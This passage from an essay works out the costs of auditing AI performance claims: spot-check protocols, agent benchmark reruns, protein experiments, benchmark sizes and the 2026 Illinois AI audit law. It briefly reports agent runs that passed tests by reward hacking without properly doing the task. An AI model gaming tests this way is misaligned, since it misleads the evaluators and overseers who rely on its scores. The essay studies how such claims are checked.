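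A prover also doesn't help with a claim that a model almost never fails. At the hospital's prices, ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 300 answers without a failure and costs about $1,600, while ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes 30,000 such answers and costs about $157,000.

### Agents that run for hours

In longer agent tasks, running the model is the main expense. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 77 tasks, such as repairing a faulty analysis of climate data, with up to three hours for each. A task cost $3.71 on average with Hunyuan hy4 and $397.16 with GPT-6 Astra, so one pass through all the tasks cost between about $285 and $30,600. These estimates use list prices and ignore discounts for text the agent resends, so actual bills may be lower.

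Astra solved 37 of the 77 tasks. Suppose its developer claims this result, and the auditor wants to know whether the developer has overstated it by more than 4 points, which would take at least four false successes. Any false success must be among the 37 tasks that the developer says Astra solved, so the auditor only needs to sample from those. Rerunning 19 of them at random would include at least one of the four false successes with 95% probability. Sampling from all 77 tasks would take 40 reruns to give the same assurance, at a cost of about $15,900.

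Successful runs are also cheaper. Li and colleagues found that Astra's runs cost an average of $101 on solved tasks and $664 on unsolved ones. If the claim is true, the 19 reruns would cost about $1,900, one sixteenth of the price of the full suite.

This works only if the agent solves the same tasks again. If each rerun succeeds 95% of the time, an honest developer passes all 19 reruns only 38% of the time. Repeatability is a real concern, as *CFAgentBench* describes a "reliability collapse" when agents have to get the same job right five times. The auditor could instead replay the commands the agent issued, which costs almost nothing and shows whether they solve the task, but not whether the claimed model chose them.

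The automatic grade may also be wrong. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) describes a rerun of part of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, that took 156 runs and cost about $115. Two runs passed by reward hacking, satisfying the test without properly doing the task. To catch this, an auditor has to pay someone to read the logs, so the label is no longer free. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* excluded one agent from its analysis after an automated check of the logs showed that test data had leaked to the agent.

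The auditor can save money by stopping some runs early. *EarlyEval* (2026) uses the first part of an agent's run to predict whether it will succeed, and reports that this cuts computation while preserving success rates and rankings. An auditor could treat the prediction like a judge's score and correct it by letting a random sample of runs finish. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, the first hour accounted for 18% of spending and the third hour for 51%. If a prediction after one hour had a correlation of 0.9 with the final result, the best mix of short and full runs would cut the bill by about 40%. At a correlation of 0.7, it would save only 11%.

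A claim about new tasks is much more expensive to check, because someone has to write them. For a success rate near 50% and a gap of 10 points, an auditor working alone needs about 380 tasks and a spot check needs about 2,000. If each task takes an engineer a day to write, at an assumed $800, an auditor working alone would pay about $460,000 for the tasks and Astra's runs together. With a spot check, the auditor would pay $1.6 million, nearly all of it for tasks. The cost of writing tasks therefore determines which method is cheaper here, rather than the cost of running the model, as with the fixed suite.

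### A model checked by experiment

In Canetti and colleagues' protein example, samples are nearly free because a researcher can list the proteins of interest. We assume that each laboratory experiment to check whether two proteins interact costs $5,000. The calculation below uses an error rate of about 15% and a gap of 10 points.

- An auditor working alone needs about 200 experiments, which cost $1 million.
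- With one company's results to check, the auditor needs 74 experiments, or $370,000. The company needs about 1,000, or $5 million.
- A cheaper laboratory test could play the role of the judge model. With a correlation of 0.9, the auditor needs at least 37 full experiments, or $185,000, plus the price of many cheap tests.
- With two companies, one of them honest, the auditor needs one experiment for $5,000. Each company still pays about $1 million.

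The company pays less if it can reuse experiments it has already done. However, it may have trained the model on those results, in which case they provide little evidence of how well the model works on new proteins.

Choosing between two models can be much cheaper than certifying an error rate. If the auditor only wants to avoid choosing a model that makes more than twice as many errors as the other, about 24 experiments on proteins where the two predictions differ are enough for 95% confidence. At $5,000 per experiment, this costs the auditor $120,000 alone, or $5,000 if two competing companies do the experiments. With the earlier limit of 10% more errors, the auditor would need 1,200 experiments, which would cost $6 million.

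### How large are real benchmarks?

The table shows the smallest gap that an auditor working alone could detect if each benchmark's tasks were a random sample from a larger population. It assumes a success rate near 50%, one attempt per task and a 5% chance of error.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|
| *CFAgentBench* | 40 | 31 points |
| *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* | 77 | 22 points |
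| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 21 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 9 points |

Detecting a gap of 4 points takes about 2,400 tasks, and detecting a gap of 1 point takes about 38,000. Some benchmarks repeat their tasks. In Terminal-Bench, for example, each agent attempts all 89 tasks five times (*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, 2026). This averages out the agent's own randomness but not the luck in which tasks were chosen. Samples with human labels are similarly small, with 80 items in *Chain of Risk* and about 90 in *MHSafeEval*.

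Finding enough realistic tasks with reliable tests can be harder than paying to run them. *EarlyEval* puts the cost of one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, at several hundred dollars. At that rate, running 2,400 similar tasks would cost a few thousand dollars.

### Who could do the work now?

On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed the first US state law requiring independent audits of large AI developers, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Senate Bill 315). According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, its main duties fall on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028.

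Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the required audit, unlike those priced above, as a check of whether the developer complied with the Act and whether its internal controls work. A developer could pass by following its stated testing procedure, even if that procedure gave an imprecise error rate. But the Act also requires developers to describe how they use independent third parties to evaluate catastrophic risks, so outside evaluators have some role in testing the models.

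A spot check could fit into such an audit. Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for its work. If these include stored answers and scores from the developer's own tests, the auditor could pick 185 of the answers at random and have them scored again. Because the developer would already have paid for the full set, the main objection to the total cost would no longer apply. For a claim about patients or other users, though, the auditor would also need new questions and a way to run the same model on them.

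The developer is the natural prover, and pharmacists or laboratories can supply ground truth. It is less clear who can act as the verifier. The Act requires auditors with technical expertise in AI safety, but Bramwell (2026) argues in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that no such profession exists. Early audits may need both an accounting firm, which knows how to sample records and stay independent, and an AI evaluation group, which knows how to test models.

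The rules on payment also affect the choice of protocol. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, the developer hires and pays the auditor, and the fee can't depend on the result. A developer that pays for both its own evaluations and the auditor's has little reason to do 6,400 evaluations so that the auditor can do 1,000 fewer. Paying the auditor to work alone would usually be cheaper. The fee rule would also seem to prevent the auditor from earning a reward for exposing false scores, so a rival evaluator with that incentive would need a separate contract.

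Other parties will see only part of the result. The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. A second auditor could repeat the checks with a public audit set and a full list of scores, but not with the published summary alone.

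These protocols are still some way from use in such audits. Couteau and colleagues say they are not proposing an auditing system that is usable end to end, and Canetti and colleagues offer proofs but no trial. Neither paper shows that a regulator, developer or audit firm has adopted the method. A first trial could be fairly cheap if a developer had a fixed set of questions with undisputed correct answers and had already scored several thousand responses to them. At the hospital's prices, rescoring 185 of those responses would cost less than $1,000.
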